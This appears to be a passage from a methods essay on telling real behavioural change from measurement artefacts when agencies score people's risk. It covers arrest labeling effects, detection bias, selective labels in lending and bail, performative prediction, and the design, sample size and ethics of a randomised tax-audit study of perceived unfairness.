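Self-reports sometimes show that behaviour did change. In the California study, the estimated share of boys admitting violence fell from 47 to 30 per cent among those who got the lightest response, often an essay or an apology letter, but rose from 33 to 53 per cent among those whom a court formally found to have broken the law. Motz and colleagues found that contact with the justice system increased later misbehaviour even when they compared twins. *How Arrest Impacts Delinquency Over Time Between and Within Individuals*, which draws on four rounds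 of a national US survey, also found that young people's delinquency rose after an arrest. An official label therefore probably changes some people's behaviour, particularly when the response is harsh, but arrest records can make the change look much larger than it is.

Self-reports have their own errors. In *Youth recidivism*, about 10 per cent of young people reported an arrest over two years and 17 per cent of their caregivers reported one, but court files showed new charges against 35 per cent. Some charges did not follow an arrest, so the figures need not match, but the gap is large. These errors matter most if a label changes how honestly people answer. Suppose 40 per cent of arrested teenagers reoffend, compared with 30 per cent of the others, but a quarter of the arrested reoffenders deny it while the others answer honestly. Both groups would then report a reoffending rate of 30 per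 cent, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the arrest changed only the record.

The doubt about official records also applies to the court studies in Boston, Texas and Virginia. It is probably smaller there than in the studies of teenagers, because the authorities in the court studies already knew everyone in both groups.

### Two explanations for one record

In the earlier retraining example, defiance produced a recorded rate of 0.20 + 0.3 × *s*, where *s* is the score. Closer watching can produce exactly the same numbers. Suppose 40 per cent of people break the rule whatever their score, but the agency checks high scorers more thoroughly, so that its chance of detecting a violation is 0.5 + 0.75 × *s*. The recorded rate is then

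0.40 × (0.5 + 0.75 × *s*) = 0.20 + 0.3 × *s*

Retraining therefore takes the score through the same series as before, and it settles at 0.286.

| | Defiance | Closer watching |
|---|---|---|
| True rule-breaking with a score of 0 | 20% | 40% |
| Share detected with a score of 0 | 100% | 50% |
| True rule-breaking at the resting point | 28.6% | 40% |
| Share detected at the resting point | 100% | 71.4% |
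| Recorded rule-breaking at the resting point | 28.6% | 28.6% |

The agency cannot tell which explanation is right from scores and recorded rates, however many years of them it collects. The difference matters because dropping the score would cut rule-breaking by 8.6 percentage points if the cause is defiance, but would only make the agency miss more violations if the other explanation is right.

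Behaviour and the record can move in opposite directions. If a score frightens some people into complying, and actual rule-breaking falls from 40 to 36 per cent while the detection rate rises from 50 to 72 per cent, recorded rule-breaking goes up from 20 to 26 per cent. The agency would wrongly conclude that the score had provoked defiance.

Closer monitoring does not always inflate the number of recorded offences. On public transport, passengers without a ticket may avoid inspectors in uniform. *Visible or Covert?* (2026) cites Egu and Bonnel's warning that visible checks may therefore underestimate fare evasion, and describes evidence that plainclothes inspectors catch more passengers without a valid ticket.

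Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, give a general formula for the problem. Let α be the chance that the record wrongly shows the outcome for someone who did not have it, and β the chance that the record misses it in someone who did. Then

recorded rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

and both α and β can depend on the decision the agency made. Their example is a care programme for high-risk patients, where an algorithm used the cost of a patient's care to stand for medical need. Among patients outside the programme, α was 0.37 and β was 0.39. Among those enrolled, α was 0.64 and β was 0.13, probably because closer medical supervision leads to more treatment and so to higher costs. If 30 per cent of patients in both groups had a high medical need, the records would show 44 per cent outside the programme and 71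 per cent inside it.

An agency that knows α and β can reverse the formula:

true rate = (recorded rate − α) ÷ (1 − α − β)

With closer watching, α is 0 and β is 0.286, so the true rate is 0.286 ÷ 0.714, or 40 per cent. α and β are difficult to find, because the agency needs some cases in which it knows the truth, or assumptions in their place. Guerdan and colleagues also assume that the error rates are the same for everyone who gets the same decision, which would be false if, for example, auditors looked harder at some occupations than others.

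Tax agencies are unusually well placed to tell changed behaviour from changed records. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) explains that the IRS's National Research Program audits a random sample of returns to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, separately from the audits the IRS uses to collect money. Risk scores do not determine which returns are sampled, so a change in scoring cannot by itself change the estimate.

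Even a random audit misses some evasion. *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and its Detection* (Feinstein, 1991) uses one equation for how much people evade and another for the fraction that auditors detect, and examines how detection varies between IRS examiners. If, for example, one examiner finds evasion in 30 per cent of returns and another finds it in 20 per cent of a similar batch, the second has missed at least a third of the cases. But comparing examiners can't reveal well-hidden income that both of them miss.

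### People whose outcomes are missing

When an agency refuses or detains people, there may be no record of their behaviour to correct, a problem researchers call selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail as an example. Whether a defendant waits for trial in jail depends on the bail the judge sets and on whether the defendant can pay it. Records of how released defendants behaved therefore underrepresent poor people as well as those whom judges thought dangerous.

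*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes an outcome that exists but is hidden from one that never occurs. An unaudited tax return is either correct or not, and an auditor could still find out which. But if a bank refuses a loan, the applicant neither repays it nor defaults on it, so there is no outcome for a later investigation to find.

Without further assumptions, researchers can only give a range. Suppose a lender accepts 700 of 1,000 applicants and 70 of them default. If none of the 300 refused applicants would have defaulted, the default rate for all applicants is 7 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 37 per cent. If researchers have good reason to think that 10 to 40 per cent of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the range narrows to 10 to 19 per cent.

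Valdrighi and colleagues show how a lender can narrow such ranges by using the repayments of similar people whom an earlier model accepted. The method works only if changing the model does not greatly change people's chance of repaying. It therefore assumes a limit on the reaction that a study of perceived unfairness tries to measure.

Another approach is to use the records of similar people who got the other decision. A lender could use accepted applicants to estimate whether refused applicants with the same income and debts would have repaid. But *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a human decision maker may know things that are not in the data. A judge may see two defendants with identical files and detain only the one who threatened a witness in court. Exact answers require assuming that nothing outside the data affected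 both the decision and the outcome, and that every kind of person had some chance of either decision.

Missing outcomes are a particular obstacle to research on perceived unfairness, because the people a system refuses are the most likely to feel wronged. A lender that studies resentment using its own loan records leaves out nearly all the applicants it refused. To include them, it would have to look at behaviour that is still possible after a refusal, such as whether they pay their other bills or apply again.

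### Why randomising the decision is not enough

A risk score is usually a fixed formula, so everyone with the same data gets the same score. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove that this can make the effect of the score impossible to separate from the effect of the data. Suppose a bank charges higher interest to borrowers with heavy debts, and they default more often. The debts or the interest might be the cause, and the bank has no heavily indebted borrowers at the low rate for comparison.

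They identify three conditions that can help. The bank can add a little randomness to its scores, so that similar borrowers get different ones. It can also sort borrowers into a few broad bands, which separates nearly identical people on either side of a boundary. The third condition is that the scoring model is more complicated than the real relationship between data and outcomes. In all three cases the bank must keep the score it gave each person, which ordinary datasets often leave out. The method also assumes that the scores do not change who applies, and the taxpayers who stopped filing after an audit would break that assumption.

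Randomising the score or the decision, like randomising the script at a traffic stop, shows only the total effect. Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2012) show in *Experiments and Causal Mechanisms* that, without further assumptions, it does not even show whether the effect through an intermediate step, such as perceived unfairness, is positive or negative.

For example, a tax agency might freeze refunds at random. Of 1,000 taxpayers, 300 would feel wronged only if their refund were frozen. Freezing it raises rule-breaking in this group from 20 to 30 per cent and doesn't change anyone else's behaviour. Anger might account for the whole 10-point increase, or the lack of money might add 15 points while anger removes 5, because angry taxpayers take care not to give the agency another excuse. The trial would produce the same data in both cases.

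Among people whose refunds were frozen, those who feel wronged may differ from those who don't in temperament or in how badly they needed the money, so comparing the two groups raises the same problem as with the impatient drivers.

The decision may also change people's lives in ways unrelated to fairness. Rowan, Fine and colleagues (2023), in *Labeling effects of initial juvenile justice system processing decision*, studied teenagers after a first arrest. Over three years, those whom officials sent through the formal court process gained more friends who were in trouble, and fewer who were not, than those handled informally. This finding comes from interviews, so police attention does not explain it. The same change could happen to teenagers who thought the court had treated them fairly.

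*Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms* (2013), by the same three researchers, proposes experiments that also vary the intermediate step. Researchers can't directly assign a feeling of unfairness, but they can encourage or discourage it in randomly chosen people by changing how an agency treats them.

### A study that could isolate perceived unfairness

Suppose a tax agency wants to know whether feeling unfairly treated makes people file more false claims. It could take claimants whose scores fall near its audit cutoff and make three separate random choices:

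- whether it audits the claim
- whether it tells the claimant the score and what it means
- whether an audited claimant gets the usual letter, or a letter with specific reasons and a phone call from a named official

If a high score always came with an audit, nobody could separate the effect of knowing about the score from the effect of being audited. Here, some people learn their score but are not audited, and others are audited without learning that a score led to it.

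The third choice varies the procedure, so the outcome has to stay the same. The agency would apply the same rules to the same evidence, settle each case before the phone call, and give everyone the same right of appeal. The official must not present the call as a hearing, because it comes too late to affect the decision. If a call reveals a mistake, the agency should still correct it, even though the groups' outcomes will then differ slightly. The researchers would report how often this happened and keep every claimant in their randomly assigned group.

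Soon afterwards, interviewers would ask claimants how fair the process was, how likely they think another audit is, and whether they understand the rules. The last two questions matter because a phone call may also make people fear another audit or teach them the rules. Interviewers should question only a random part of each group, since asking people whether they feel wronged could itself cause resentment.

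Even then, the study would measure the effect of a fairer procedure, which is not quite the effect of perceived fairness. To separate the two, researchers could test several procedures that improve fairness in different ways, such as giving reasons, giving people a say, or answering sooner. If rule-breaking fell in proportion to the gain in perceived fairness under all of them, and did not follow changes in knowledge or fear, the pattern would be hard to explain without perceived fairness.

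The researchers would measure the outcome through random audits of the next year's returns, by examiners who do not know which group a claimant was in. Each examiner would take cases from every group, so that a strict examiner could not make one group look worse. Claimants who stop filing would have no return to audit, so the researchers would need employers' wage records, and perhaps interviews, to find out whether they were still entitled to the credit. If the agency also uses other records, it should note how each violation was found, because public tips and inspectors' discoveries depend on enforcement in different ways, as Ensign and colleagues stress for crime data.

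### How large it would have to be

The usual standard is an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if there is none. For two groups of equal size with true rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of people needed in each is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Halving the difference therefore roughly quadruples the number of people needed. The table starts from a rule-breaking rate of 20 per cent and uses the earlier rough estimate that one standard deviation of perceived fairness changes rule-breaking by 4 percentage points. That estimate assumes that the whole survey correlation is causal.

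| Rise in rule-breaking | People in each group | Change in perceived fairness that would cause it |
|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 25% | About 1,100 | 1.25 standard deviations |
| From 20% to 22% | About 6,500 | 0.5 standard deviations |
| From 20% to 20.4% | About 158,000 | 0.1 standard deviations |

Conferences in Canberra raised perceived fairness by 0.8 standard deviations, while the police course in the hot-spots trial raised it by about 0.1 among residents. A study that only made a letter more polite could therefore need hundreds of thousands of people, so it makes sense to test a procedure that people will notice.

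Unread letters also reduce the average effect. If a procedure changes rule-breaking by 2 points among people who notice it, but only half the group notices, the average difference is 1 point, and detecting it takes about 25,600 people per group instead of 6,500.

A study that randomises both disclosure and procedure needs fewer people than two separate studies, because the same 13,000 claimants can serve to test both if neither changes the other's effect. Detecting an interaction, such as a kind explanation reducing the effect of a bad score, would take about four times as many people, assuming the interaction is as large as the separate effects.

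An agency that sends hundreds of thousands of audit letters a year could reach these numbers. But to learn whether a return is accurate, the researchers need a trained examiner to audit it, which costs far more than sending a letter. They could audit only a small random sample of claimants and use cheaper outcomes, such as whether people file at all, for the rest, though they would then detect only larger changes in false claims.

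### Whether to tell people their scores

Telling someone that a computer ranks her among the people most likely to cheat may shame or discourage her, and if the score is wrong, she suffers for someone else's mistake. It could also show a dishonest claimant how to stay below the cutoff. But someone who isn't told her score can't challenge it, and she may lose a benefit because of an error that only she could have spotted. Nobody has good evidence about whether disclosing or withholding scores does more damage, which is the best argument for a trial.

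The case for a trial is strongest where secrecy is already normal. The IRS does not currently tell people their scores, so a trial would give some claimants extra information and take nothing away from the others. Where people have a legal right to know, an agency could vary only the timing, detail or wording of what it tells them. It should not create a worse procedure for comparison, and the ordinary letter can serve as the unfair condition.

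Randomising the treatment itself is harder to justify. Boers and colleagues write that police, prosecutors and judges cannot legally decide at random whether to intervene against young offenders. But police in Milwaukee did assign arrests at random, so the limits depend on the country and the decision. Randomising audits near the cutoff is easier to justify than randomising arrests, because people on either side have nearly the same score and the agency cannot audit all of them anyway.

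Asking for consent beforehand would make people think about fairness and might deter the most resentful, the people researchers most need to study, from taking part. Not asking means experimenting on people who cannot refuse to deal with the agency. A reasonable compromise might be for the agency to announce publicly that it is testing its procedures, and to offer everyone their score and a chance to correct it at the end. An independent ethics board would have to approve the plan and could stop the trial if a group fared clearly worse. A late correction will not make up for a year without the credit, so the agency should fix obvious errors as soon as it finds them, even if that weakens the comparison.

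Measuring behaviour can also harm people. Random audits draw criticism because they burden taxpayers who have done nothing wrong, and a study of this size would need thousands of audits. Surveys that ask people to admit offences expose them to prosecution if the answers leak. Beardslee and colleagues had a Privacy Certificate from the US Department of Justice, which barred them from disclosing what the boys told them even under subpoena, with exceptions for abuse and serious plans to hurt someone. Without such protection, people with the most to hide would have good reason to lie, and an agency that runs both the study and the enforcement would find it hard to persuade them that honest answers were safe.
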